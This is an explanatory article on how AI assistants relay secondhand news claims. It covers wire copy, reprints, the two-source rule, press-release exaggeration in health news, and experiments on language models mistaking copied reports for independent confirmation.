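# How AI assistants should convey the evidential status of secondhand news claims

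## How a news claim reaches an AI assistant

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, that answers questions in ordinary language. People ask these programs about news such as elections, wars and medical discoveries. An assistant has no reporters and does not witness events, so nearly everything it can tell a user about the news is a secondhand claim, a statement it knows only because someone else reported it.

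Most of what people know about the world came from someone else, so being secondhand doesn't by itself make a claim defective. A careful newspaper reader keeps some doubt and judges the claim's evidential status, meaning who is making it, how they know, and how likely it is to be true as worded. An assistant that condenses several pages into one sentence can leave out the information needed to judge this. A user who reads its sentence about strokes, for example, then can't tell whether the claim came from a clinical trial or a marketing department.

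### Releases, wires, reprints and aggregators

Many news stories start with a press release, which the press office of a university, company or ministry sends to journalists to announce the organization's own news. The press office has an interest in how the story comes out. It may also be the only party so far that has talked to the people who did the work.

A news agency gathers reports and sells them to newspapers, broadcasters and websites. Three agencies operate worldwide, the Associated Press (AP), Reuters and Agence France-Presse (AFP), and they supply most of the international news in the world's newspapers. A wire story is an agency report that other outlets republish. Because customers across the political spectrum buy the same text, agency reporters traditionally attribute each piece of information to a spokesman or another source and leave out their own judgment of it.

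A reprint is a wire story or press release that another outlet publishes on its own site, whole or trimmed, often under a new headline. Reprints are one kind of copy, which is a report that repeats an earlier one, word for word or reworded, without new reporting. An independent report is one whose author gathered the information separately, though it can look exactly like a copy.

*News Report 2026* (2026), from the British media regulator Ofcom, defines an online news aggregator as a service, such as Google News or Apple News, that curates and displays stories from a range of publishers in one place. Some aggregators also write their own summaries. Ofcom uses the word "source" only for organisations that create news stories, not for the places where people read them. By that usage, neither an aggregator nor an assistant is a source, although many people would name one if asked where they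 had heard something.

Here is an invented case, with an invented study, to show how a claim can change as it travels.

| Who wrote it | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, after an observational study of 4,000 adults | Afternoon naps are linked to fewer strokes | |
| The university's press office | Naps "may cut" the risk of stroke | A link has become a possible cause |
| A news agency | An afternoon nap "cuts" the risk | The "may" has gone |
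| Twelve news sites | The wire story, reprinted | Nothing, but there are now twelve more pages |
| An aggregator's headline writer | Naps "prevent" strokes | A lower risk has become prevention |

"Observational" means that the researchers recorded who napped and who had strokes, without telling anyone whether to nap. The naps may explain the difference in strokes, but so may other differences between people who nap and people who don't. For example, people who can lie down after lunch might have easier jobs or have been healthier to begin with. "Linked to" is consistent with either explanation, while "cuts" means that napping caused the difference. "Prevent" is stronger still. A habit that reduced strokes by a tenth would cut the risk, but a reader who saw "prevent" in the headline could easily think that nappers don't have strokes.

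Each writer in this chain made a small change to the text they received, and none of them had to lie. To someone who later searches the web, at least a dozen newsrooms seem to agree, but their coverage all comes from one story by one agency reporter. A user then asks an assistant whether naps prevent strokes.

### What the assistant adds

An assistant may answer from what it learned in training, but then it usually can't trace the claim to a particular page. For recent news it relies on retrieval. Roughly, it turns the question into a search query, gets a ranked list of pages from a search engine, and reads text from some of them. It then writes an answer, usually with links.

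The claim can be distorted at each of these points. The query tends to reuse the user's words, so a question containing "prevent" may well bring up the aggregator's page ahead of the study, where the word does not appear. The ranking determines which version the assistant reads. The assistant then writes a new paraphrase, which it may base on three reprints and not the study itself. The Forum on Information and Democracy (2026), an international body concerned with the rules of the online information space, describes AI systems as gatekeepers that select, rank, summarise and rephrase information, often obscuring where it came from. The assistant repeats what the agency and the aggregator did, and it is the last to do so before the user reads the result.

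An assistant may not draw on the news sources a user would expect. According to IPPR's *Revealed*, an analysis from a British think tank, ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera and Marie Claire than on the BBC. A user therefore can't assume that the best-known newsroom supplied the wording. This doesn't prove that the answers are worse, since any of those outlets may carry a sound report.

Some of the pages may have no human author. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 English-language questions on politics, health and the environment to four generative search engines, which write an answer and cite pages in support. It ran the text of the cited pages through a tool that detects machine writing and found AI-generated pages among them. Such tools miss some machine-written pages and flag some human-written ones, so the audit is better evidence that AI-generated pages get cited than of how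 many do. A machine-written page can be accurate. But if a program wrote it by rewording the nap headline, the page is another retelling of the same claim, and the assistant may mistake it for an independent source.

All this applies even to an assistant that paraphrases without error, because an accurate paraphrase of "naps prevent strokes" is still wrong about the study. Real assistants also make paraphrasing errors, as the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC found when they audited them.

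### How many people get news this way

The *Digital News Report 2026*, from the University of Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, is based on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. According to its chapter on assistants, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, though only 1% of people call a chatbot their main source of news. In the survey, 17% of the youngest age group use one for news, compared with 5% of the oldest. The growth comes largely from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe, but Press Gazette pointed out that use for news is not rising in the UK or the US.

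A separate survey in nine countries, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), found a similar level. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), by a co-author of that survey, reports that 9% of people in the six countries with earlier data use AI for news, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024. Ofcom's figure for British adults is much higher, at 21%, but Ofcom asks about the past month and words its questions to include news that people come across in passing, which probably explains much of the gap.

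These percentages probably understate how often people ask AI about claims from the news. Someone who asks whether naps prevent strokes is more likely to tell a pollster that they used AI for "answering factual questions", as 18% of people in the six countries did, or "advice", as 20% did, than "for news". Many people also get AI answers without going to a chatbot. Simon reports that 57% of respondents had seen or used AI-generated answers or summaries in a search engine in the past week. When the Reuters Institute looked at Google's AI summaries in the UK, Google was withholding them from searches directly about the latest news but showing them for searches about the background. The nap question looks like a background search, even though the user got the claim from the news.

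Simon reports that 72% of people who use assistants for news trust the news they get. The larger survey asked the general public in many more countries, and 20% of all respondents and 44% of chatbot users said they trust news from chatbots. The 72% and the 44% don't conflict, because the two surveys count different people. In the nine-country survey, 64% chose faster and easier answers as a reason for using AI, and only 21% said that it gives them more reliable information than other sources do.

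Somewhat under half of the people who use chatbots for news habitually click through to the original source, if their own accounts are accurate. This estimate comes from a Reuters Institute survey across 27 markets, in which 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot. The figure for search engines was 19%, but the two aren't directly comparable because so few respondents use chatbots for news. Those who do click through from chatbots are more likely than search users to say they want to verify the story or find out about its source. A third of users also ask the chatbot how reliable a news source is. So there is real demand for information about evidential status, but many people read only the chatbot's answer and won't see anything it leaves out.

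### Three questions about one claim

An assistant that has found the nap story has three things to work out before it replies:

- **Who says so, and how do they know?** A research team, by way of a university press office. They know it from records of 4,000 adults whom nobody assigned to nap or to stay awake. The release, the wire story, the twelve reprints and the aggregator's item all go back to that one study.
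- **How far has the wording drifted from the original?** A long way, from "linked to fewer strokes" to "prevent strokes".
- **How likely is the claim to be true?** That depends on which claim. That nappers in the study had fewer strokes is quite likely. That naps prevent strokes is much more doubtful on this evidence, and the assistant would have to look at other research on sleep and stroke before it could say more.

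Whether a claim was relayed accurately and whether it is true are separate questions. A ministry's false statement can reach a user word for word and correctly attributed, and a headline that overstates a study can turn out to be right when a later trial supports it. Showing that a headline distorts a study therefore does not show that the headline is false, and an assistant makes a new mistake if it tells the user "this is a myth" only because the wording changed.

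An assistant can mark evidential status with two familiar devices, attribution and hedging. Attribution means naming who made a claim, as in "the university says". Hedging means lowering the certainty of a statement with a word or phrase such as "may" or "probably", which lets the assistant indicate, more or less precisely, how likely the claim is. The two serve different purposes, though people often treat them as interchangeable ways of sounding careful.

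If the assistant replies, "Naps may prevent strokes," the user learns that there is some doubt, but not where the claim came from or what sort of study it was, and has nothing to check. If it replies, "According to the university, naps prevent strokes," the user has a source to check but can't tell how much to believe the claim. Naming the university even makes the reply worse, because it credits the university with the aggregator's word "prevent", which the university never used. Writers make this mistake when they add an attribution without first checking how far the wording has drifted from the source.

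"The university says naps may cut the risk of stroke" is accurate, but it doesn't tell the user what the assistant makes of the evidence. The "may" comes from the press office, and a quoted hedge shows only how cautious the quoted party was. News agencies have long attributed claims and left the judging to others. An assistant that copies an agency's phrasing also leaves out any judgment of the evidence, even though its user asked a direct question.

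An assistant might reply, "That isn't established. A university reported that among 4,000 adults, those who took afternoon naps had fewer strokes, but the study could not show that the naps were the reason. Headlines saying that naps 'prevent' strokes go beyond that finding." In three sentences, the assistant gives a clear verdict, identifies the source and its method, and warns that the headlines overstate the result.

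For a verdict such as "that isn't established" or "probably" to be worth anything, it has to correspond to how often the assistant turns out to be right. The name for this is calibration: the match between stated confidence and how often such statements prove true. Think of every claim to which an assistant attaches the word "probably", and suppose it means by this about seven chances in ten. If about seven in ten of those claims prove true, the assistant is well calibrated at that level. If nine in ten do, it is too timid, and if only half do, it is overconfident. No single answer can show which, since a claim that was "probably" true may be false without any fault in the "probably". (Researchers have several ways to put a number on calibration.)

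Attributing a claim changes what an assistant is asserting, and therefore how confident it should be. It is doubtful that naps prevent strokes, but nearly certain that the university says naps may cut the risk, because anyone can check the press release. An assistant could therefore attribute every statement, be right nearly every time, and be very well calibrated, while leaving a user who asked about naps with no idea what to believe about them.

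## Tracing a claim to its origin and counting independent sources

An assistant that treated the fifteen pages about the nap study as fifteen independent sources would be far too confident in its answer. Journalists face the same problem when a story spreads quickly, and they deal with it by tracing the claim back to its origin and counting the original sources.

### Working back from the pages

The credit line is the first thing to read. An agency's name usually appears in the byline, in a line at the bottom, or after the city that opens the story, as in "WARSAW, Poland (AP)". Twelve pages with the same credit count as one report, and an assistant that overlooks the credit may also name the wrong outlet as its source. A missing credit is much weaker evidence of where a story came from. *A Compromised Fourth Estate?* (Lewis, Williams and Franklin, 2008) examined 2,207 domestic news items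 from five British national newspapers. Only 1% credited the Press Association, the main domestic agency, or another agency, although 30% repeated agency copy almost word for word. The *Daily Mail* often ran such stories under the byline "Daily Mail Reporter".

The next step is to find the earliest version. Phrases like "first reported by" help, and so does searching for an unusual quotation word for word. An assistant should also check a page's date against the events it describes, because dates can mislead. In 2008 the website of the *Sun-Sentinel*, a Florida newspaper, accidentally republished a 2002 article about United Airlines going bankrupt, without its original date. Columbia Journalism Review's *Everything old is new again* recounts that Google News treated the article as new, and so did an analyst who found it there. Bloomberg distributed the analyst's item, and investors sold United's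 shares.

Pages that share passages, quotations or unusual figures then go into one group, represented by the earliest page. The fifteen nap pages form a single group.

If other reports remain, the assistant has to work out what each author found out separately, which can differ between claims in the same article. Lewis and colleagues describe a *Daily Mail* front page about new official guidelines on salt, which took its basic facts from the Press Association and added research and opinion from health campaigners. The article repeats the Press Association on what the guidelines were, but its evidence that experts disagreed with them is new reporting.

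Agencies also repeat other outlets' stories, a practice journalists call a pickup. The Baron's *News judgment and the pressure to pick up* criticises a Reuters story relaying a report in Japan's *Nikkei* that Barack Obama had settled on Lawrence Summers to run the Federal Reserve. Reuters usefully added a White House reply that Obama had not made up his mind, which counted against the claim.

Scientific papers need the same treatment. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests how models check medical claims, counts evidence as independent only if it comes from a different study, trial or group of participants. By that standard, if two papers reported on the same 4,000 adults, the second would add no independent evidence that naps prevent strokes, even if it appeared in another journal.

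Finally, the assistant should check whether the original has been corrected since others copied it. News sites usually paste agency text into their own systems, so a correction on the agency's site doesn't change the copies. A writer for Poynter (2018), an American journalism institute, checked the 149 corrections that AP issued in one month and found uncorrected versions of more than half of those stories still online elsewhere. For example, AP had reported that a Ukrainian journalist, Volodymyr Volovodyuk, died in a beating, and six days later it announced that he had survived. The first version stayed up at ABC News, Fox News and *The Seattle Times*, among others, so an assistant that went with the majority would conclude that he was dead. AP's standards editor, John Daniszewski, said that outlets that had used a story were responsible for passing on the correction.

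One current page from the agency should therefore outweigh any number of old copies. Archives may be no better than news sites at showing corrections. *Setting the Record Straight*, an older study by Cosgrove, Norelli and Putnam, looked up well-known cases of plagiarism and fabrication in databases such as LexisNexis and ProQuest, and found that the providers mostly had not attached or linked corrections to the original stories. The lack of a correction is also weak evidence that a story is accurate. The journalism professor Scott Maier studied factual errors reported to ten daily newspapers and found that 97% had gone uncorrected.

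### The two-source rule

Many newsrooms won't publish a sensitive claim until two independent sources support it. The rule became famous through *The Washington Post*'s Watergate reporting in the 1970s, which relied on people the paper couldn't name. It has been standard procedure at many newspapers ever since, according to *A Source of Embarrassment* (Robertson, 1997). The American public broadcaster PBS generally requires producers to have at least two authoritative, independent sources on the record before they include breaking news or controversial assertions.

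In this rule, a source is a person or document with its own access to the facts. Two newspapers that quote the same official share one source. A newspaper that has spoken to two eyewitnesses has two sources. The rule guards against an informant who is lying or mistaken, because a second informant with separate knowledge is unlikely to give the same false account. A second newspaper that quotes the first informant will repeat the false account.

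A false alarm in November 2022 shows how counting outlets can mislead. AP sent an alert that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, a NATO member, and killed two people. Its report relied on one anonymous American intelligence official, according to the Associated Press' *Correction* (2022), and the missiles had most likely come from Ukraine's own air defences. The Spokesman-Review's *How an anonymous source raised false alarm of Russian strike on Poland* describes how other media spread the alert before AP replaced the story with a correction a day later. Bauder (2022), in *AP fires reporter, reviews sourcing rules after Poland missile-strike error*, reported that AP fired the reporter and began reviewing its rules on anonymous sources. Anyone who looked for a second outlet that evening could have found one that was only repeating AP's alert.

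Newsrooms sometimes accept a single source. The BBC's *Sourcing Text and Pictures*, an internal guide for its news website, sets two independent sources as the basic rule but accepts a single AP report on a White House statement. This is reasonable because one competent reporter can establish what the White House said, though not whether it is true. Another edition of the guide lets the BBC's UK desk sometimes run a story based on a Press Association report alone, but treats details such as a specific death toll with caution until someone has confirmed them.

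According to the BBC guide, editors should also know when a Reuters correspondent is a trusted BBC stringer, a freelance reporter who files for both. An editor may have more confidence in that stringer's Reuters story, but if the stringer files it for the BBC too, the two reports still come from one source.

### How much of the news is copied

Lewis and colleagues compared news items from two weeks in 2006 with agency copy and publicity material. They found that 30% were nearly verbatim agency copy and another 19% relied mainly on it. When they included press releases and other publicity, 60% of newspaper stories came wholly or mainly from material prepared by others. Only 12% contained no such material that the researchers could detect, and the true figure was probably lower because publicity work often leaves no trace. Health stories relied on publicity the most.

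Much of the public relations material reached the newspapers through news agencies. Of the 259 stories that appeared to come entirely from such material, 47% closely matched agency copy. A wire story can therefore be based on a press release, and an assistant that traces a claim only as far as the agency may not have found its origin.

These figures are twenty years old and cover one country. For a larger and somewhat more recent sample, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, drew 200,000 English-language articles at random from a web archive of news covering 2017 to 2019. Their program linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy from another outlet. The team then labelled 150 of the linked pairs according to why the texts matched:

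| Kind of dependence | What happened | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wire copy | Both outlets ran the same agency story | 52 |
| Same owner | Titles in one media group shared an article | 40 |
| Syndication | An outlet licensed non-agency material, such as a column | 22 |
| Press release | Both outlets reproduced the same release or statement | 8 |
| Aggregator | One outlet republished the other's article | 1 |
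| Detector error | Different stories shared stock text, such as a login notice | 27 |

An AI assistant drafted these labels. Two of the researchers later labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts, and agreed with each other every time on whether a pair was dependent. Judging by the table, looking for agency credits doesn't seem to be enough, because sharing within a media group and syndication together account for more pairs than wire copy does. A reader who doesn't know who owns two local papers has no obvious way to spot the connection.

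The 18.9% doesn't mean that copying has declined since 2006. Lewis and colleagues compared each story with what the agencies had sent out. Metales and colleagues could find a copy only if both texts were in their sample, which held about 28% of the archive, and the wording was still close. They call their figure a lower bound.

### What a copy is worth

An example shows how much the number of independent reports matters. Suppose an assistant gives a claim a probability of 0.2 before reading anything (the prior), and a report of this kind is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false (a likelihood ratio of 3). The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The starting odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and each independent report multiplies them by 3. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts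 them back into a probability.

- **Three independent reports:** 0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75, and 6.75 / 7.75 = 0.87.
- **Three copies of one report:** 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and 0.75 / 1.75 = 0.43.

The claim is probably true if the reports are independent and probably false if they all copy one source, although the search results might look identical. The error from treating copies as independent grows with their number. An assistant that made this mistake with twelve reprints would calculate a probability above 0.9999, when the correct probability is still 0.43.

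Giving a reprint no weight seems reasonable, because there isn't much sign that editors routinely check what they reprint. If they did, an editor's choice to run a story would be some evidence for it, since the editor might have dropped it if something looked wrong. Lewis and colleagues found 112 newspaper articles built on specific factual claims. The newspaper offered no corroboration in 70% of them and thorough corroboration in only 12%.

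Sources that are only partly independent are harder to count. Nieman Reports' *How Journalists Use Sources* records a discussion that began when an audience member at a conference called "independent source" an oxymoron. The objection is fair, because two officials who confirm a story may both have read the same memo. If two reporters interview the same spokesman separately, the second interview makes it less likely that somebody misheard, but it doesn't help if the spokesman was wrong.

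Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much evidence such reports provide. In their model, each report is right 65% of the time, and dependence, on a scale from 0 to 1, measures how strongly the errors of reports from the same source are correlated. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports at a dependence of 0, as 1.70 at 0.3 and as 1.27 at 0.6. At 1, they are pure copies and count as one report. In the worked example above, this kind of model gives a probability of about 0.6 at a dependence of 0.3 and about 0.5 at 0.6.

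A simpler formula applies when the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and have the same spread. If the errors of *k* reports have correlation ρ, the reports are worth *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] independent ones. As *k* grows, this approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.3, a thousand reports are worth about 3.3 independent ones.

Some recent models do this calculation accurately when given the numbers. Shao and colleagues described 2,976 simulated cases to several models and told them how dependent the reports were. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but one or two cases each. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence.

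The researchers also tried adding an instruction to count each source only once. This made Opus's and Sol's answers worse whenever the reports were less than fully dependent, because the two models followed it and discarded real evidence. Haiku's answers got worse when dependence was low and better when it was high. The instruction suits reprints but is too strict for reports by two reporters who questioned the same spokesman.

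Search results don't include a figure for how much reports depend on one another. When Shao and colleagues replaced the exact figures in the prompt with a description in words, Opus matched the exact answer in only 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. For models like these, finding out where the reports came from is harder than doing the arithmetic.

### Whether models take copies for confirmation

Metales and colleagues tested whether models treat copies of a report as confirmation, using claims that no model could have learned in training. They invented people and wrote statements about them, such as where a person was born, making half the statements true in the invented world and half false. They then gave a model short news reports that made one of these claims, each attributed to an invented outlet, and the model answered whether the claim was "True" or "False".

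The four judges were Meta's Llama 3.2 and Microsoft's phi4, which are small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None was a leading model by late 2026, when the experiment took place. Some prompts included a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. The table shows the share of 80 false claims that each judge accepted.

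| Judge | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies with the note | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Without any report, the judges accepted almost none of these claims. They accepted true and false claims about the invented people at nearly the same rates, which was reasonable because the reports were their only evidence. The mistake is the rise in acceptance from the first column to the second, since two more copies of a report add no evidence. The extra copies moved Llama 3.2 and phi4 from rejecting most of the claims to accepting most of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise was too small to rule out chance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost no room to rise because it already accepted nearly every claim after one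 report.

Forcing a choice between two answers didn't cause the effect. When the judges could also answer "Unsure", phi4 did so for 68% of the false claims after one report, but it answered "True" for 96% after three copies of that report.

Adding copies did not always raise acceptance, which fell to 44% for Llama 3.2 and 50% for phi4 when there were ten copies. Llama 3.2 seems to have responded mainly to the number of outlet names, since it accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from the same outlet. This behaviour fits earlier findings that repetition can overturn a model's preference for more reputable sources.

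The note about the shared source made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4, but Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected. Three reprints are still as much evidence as one report, and Gemini had accepted 64% of the claims when it saw a single report. With the note, it rejected every claim, including the true ones. When it was given the option to answer "Unsure", it did so every time, which is a more sensible response. A false note claiming that identical copies were independent did not significantly raise any judge's acceptance. So for Gemini 2.5 Pro a provenance note works as a warning, and a note that wrongly reported a shared source would make it reject true news.

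### Showing the model one report per chain

One remedy is to tell a model about copies, and another is to remove them before it reads them. Metales and colleagues tried the second by showing the judge only the earliest report in each chain, their term for a group of reports that their program has linked as copies. In a simulated month of news, each false claim had one original report and ten copies, and the judge reconsidered a claim as new reports came in.

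Every judge accepted fewer of the copied lies under this arrangement. The rate fell from 56% to 35% for Llama 3.2, from 57% to 33% for phi4, from 75% to 65% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 63% to 47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Acceptance of true claims also fell, by at most 4.2 percentage points on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved the least because it usually accepted a claim on the basis of one report, which removing copies doesn't change.

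A mechanical two-source rule did badly in the same simulation. A system that accepted any claim found in two chains, without a judge, accepted 57% of the copied lies and rejected the half of the true claims that had reached it through only one chain. The program caught 92% of lightly edited copies, but each lie had ten copies, so the chance of mistaking at least one for a second source was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. Journalists use the two-source rule alongside their own judgment. An assistant that only counted sources would suppress true exclusives and still accept lies spread by large copying networks.

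#### Reworded copies

Tracing a claim and counting its independent sources both depend on recognising copies, and rewording defeats the usual method. A program breaks each article into overlapping runs of five words and counts how many runs two articles share. A newspaper that trims a wire story leaves most of the runs intact, but a rewriter who changes every fifth word can destroy all of them without changing any facts. When Metales and colleagues had three language models rewrite 200 articles, keeping every fact, name and number, the program linked none of the 600 rewrites to their originals. This matters for an assistant because some pages it retrieves may be machine-written rewrites of others.

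The team therefore tried an entity-novelty test, which measures what share of the people, places, organisations, dates, amounts and quotations in the later article are missing from the earlier one. A reporter who covers an event independently usually adds something new, such as another witness or a different number, while a rewriter mostly reuses what is there. If the share is below 40%, the test flags the later article as a copy. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, 90% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 81% of Llama 3.2's, and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs that two researchers had labelled as independent reports. An older technique that compares weighted word counts separated rewrites from independent reports about equally well, so the advantage over text matching doesn't depend on this one test.

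The researchers then inserted their claims into 15,084 real articles and ran both detectors on them. This table gives the share of lies accepted with all reports shown and with one report per chain.

| How the lie spread | phi4 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57% → 9% | 56% → 7% |
| Rewrites | 67% → 14% | 62% → 9% |
| Rewrites with invented details | 67% → 34% | 62% → 25% |

The results for reprints somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the team used the same text matcher to find those reprints. The results for rewrites don't have this problem. The share of true claims accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and by 10 for Llama 3.2, which had relied on repetition to accept true claims as well as false ones.

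The bottom row shows that a rewriter can pass as a reporter on this test by making up a witness or a number. The test's weakness on ordinary rewrites may matter more for news. When a journalist rewrites a wire story or a press release, the article usually gains some names and figures of its own, and the test flagged only 17% of such articles. Lewis and colleagues found newspapers doing this kind of rewriting every day. The test also can't distinguish a copy from a contradiction, because "the minister confirmed" and "the minister denied" both mention the same minister.

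To recognize that a person has rewritten one article from another, an assistant still needs the clues journalists use. These include agency credits, common ownership, a shared press release, publication within hours of the original, and a mistake that appears in both articles.

#### Sources that collude

If two outlets agree in advance to publish the same falsehood and each writes its own article with its own details, there is no copying to detect. In the run on real articles, phi4 accepted 62% of such lies when it saw all the reports and 61% when it saw one report per chain. Llama 3.2 accepted 30% either way.

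Setting the detector to merge reports more readily would catch some of these pairs, but it would also merge honest reports. In the simulation, phi4 accepted 58% of the colluding lies and 49% of the truths when the detector wrongly merged 5% of independent chains. When that error rate rose to 30%, phi4 accepted 48% of the lies and 42% of the truths. Two honest reporters who witnessed the same event can produce texts with exactly the same pattern of agreement as two liars who planned their story. To tell them apart, an assistant would need evidence from outside the articles, such as who owns the outlets or what the outlets have published before.

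## Estimating how far a claim has been distorted on the way

An assistant that has found the study behind a news story can compare the two. Often it can't, because the story doesn't name the paper or the paper is behind a paywall. The assistant then has to estimate how likely it is that the story claims more than the study does. For health news, it can start from good evidence, most of it from psychologists at Cardiff University who compared papers, press releases and news stories claim by claim.

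### Four common distortions

Researchers have most often studied correlation retold as cause, as happened with the nap study. Other differences between people could explain such a correlation, or the supposed effect may be the cause, as when a disease leads people to drink more.

A second distortion is presenting animal results as human ones. Sometimes the writer leaves out the species, so that a sentence about "a pregnant mother's stress level" describes an experiment on rodents. This matters in medicine because, by one estimate, fewer than 10% of findings from animal and other non-human research reach clinical use.

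Writers also turn findings into advice. "Nappers had fewer strokes" becomes "take a nap after lunch", although advice needs more support than a finding. Napping has to cause the benefit, the benefit has to outweigh any harm, and both have to hold for the reader.

Finally, caveats such as "this study cannot show that naps were the reason" get lost when someone shortens the text. Every sentence that remains may be accurate, so a reader who has only the news story can't easily tell that anything is missing.

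### How often news stories overstate a study

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected all 462 health-related press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 about published studies. They then found the paper behind each release and 668 news stories about the same research.

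For studies that only observed people, the researchers rated how causal the main claim's wording was on a seven-point scale. The examples here use naps instead of the original's wine and cancer.

| Level | Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No statement | The text doesn't relate naps to strokes |
| 2 | No relation | Naps make no difference to strokes |
| 3 | Correlational | Naps are associated with fewer strokes |
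| 4 | Ambiguous | Naps are linked to fewer strokes |
| 5 | Conditional | Naps might reduce strokes |
| 6 | Can cause | Naps can reduce strokes |
| 7 | Unconditional | Naps reduce strokes |

The researchers took the main claim of a release or story from its title and first two sentences. They counted it as an overstatement if it ranked higher than the strongest claim in the paper's abstract or discussion. By this measure, the university's press office had already overstated the nap study when it changed "linked to" (level 4) to "may cut" (level 5). The news agency's "cuts" and the aggregator's "prevent" are both at level 7, because the scale measures how firmly a sentence asserts a cause, not how large an effect it claims.

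The team compared advice and statements about humans with the paper in a similar way. The table shows how many releases went beyond the paper, and how many news stories did so depending on whether the release had.

| Kind of overstatement | Releases | Stories, if the release overstated | Stories, if it did not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Stronger causal claim from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
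| Non-human result applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

For causal claims, the odds that a story overstated the study were 0.81 / 0.19, or about 4.3, when the press release had overstated it. They were 0.18 / 0.82, or about 0.22, when the release had not. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of about 20. The odds ratio of 56 for non-human research is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 211, because the sample contained only 115 such stories.

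These results are correlational, as Sumner and colleagues acknowledge. A journalist and a press officer might read the same paper and independently make the same mistake. Copying is the more likely explanation for most of the pattern, since Lewis and colleagues had found that journalists rely heavily on publicity material for health news. Universities rarely issue a release without the scientists' approval, so press officers are not necessarily the main ones to blame.

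The study found no clear sign that overstating findings gets press offices more coverage, though they may do it for that reason. Among releases about correlational studies, 57% of the overstated ones and 50% of the others led to at least one news story, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The paper is an imperfect standard. Some researchers word their conclusions too cautiously, so a stronger claim in the news may be justified. Others overstate their results, which this method can't detect. Sumner and colleagues think the second problem is more common, so they regard their rates as underestimates.

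### What later samples found

*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with 348 releases that the same universities issued in the first halves of 2014 and 2015. The result for causal claims was almost the same. News stories overstated the research 82% of the time when the release had overstated it, and 16% otherwise.

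The share of releases that applied non-human results to people fell from 36% to 21%, probably because most of the universities had signed an agreement to mention animal research openly in their publicity. Some researchers and press officers had previously avoided the subject so as not to identify their animal laboratories. The connection with the news remained, with 72% of stories applying the results to people when the release did and 9% when it did not.

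The result for advice did not hold up. Stories gave stronger advice than the paper in 49% of cases when the release did and in 60% when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Bratton and colleagues attribute this to how they defined stronger advice. If a study linked chocolate to less disease and a responsible journalist warned readers not to eat too much of it, the coders would have counted the warning as an overstatement. An assistant should therefore be wary of added advice mainly when that advice recommends what was studied.

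A Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues cite found the same connection between press releases and news. But in that sample, overstated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to get coverage, so the British finding that overstatement does not increase coverage may not apply everywhere.

Scientific journals also issue press releases. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined 534 of them, from journals such as *The Lancet*, *Nature* and the *BMJ*. About 21% of those on correlational studies overstated the causal claim, compared with 33% of the university releases. Again, news stories usually overstated the claim when the release did (80%, compared with 26% when it did not).

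The team then combined the journal and university samples to study caveats. Only 14% of releases about correlational research included a caveat about the causal claim. When a release had one, 46% of the resulting stories did too, compared with 10% when it didn't. Caveats didn't seem to put journalists off, since 63% of the releases with one received coverage, compared with 47% of the rest. But releases with caveats were no less likely to overstate their main claim, so a sentence about limitations near the end of a story doesn't guarantee that the headline is sound.

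#### The fall from 28% to 13%

Press officers paid a lot of attention to the 2014 study, which was published that December. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) checked whether practice changed afterwards. They compared releases from January to June 2014 with releases from the same months of 2015, using the original universities and the *BMJ*. The share of releases with a causal overstatement fell from 28% to 13%.

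The study may have caused some of this drop, but 2014 could also have been an unusually bad year. A similar analysis of the 2011 releases gives 19%, and the confidence intervals are wide (16% to 45% for 2014 and 6% to 25% for 2015). The share of news stories with an overstatement went from 30% to 20%, but this change was not statistically significant.

These percentages use a narrower definition of overstatement than the 2014 one. Readers don't reliably treat "may cut" as a stronger claim than "linked to", so Bratton and colleagues counted only levels 6 and 7 as overstatements. They also left out papers that already made a causal claim. Under this definition, the nap story first counts as overstated one step later, at the news agency.

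### Where an overstated story got its wording

If an assistant knows that a news story overstates a correlational study, it can use the Cardiff figures to estimate roughly how likely it is that the press release overstated the study first. Of the 261 stories on correlational studies in the 2014 paper, 92 came from overstated releases and 169 from other releases.

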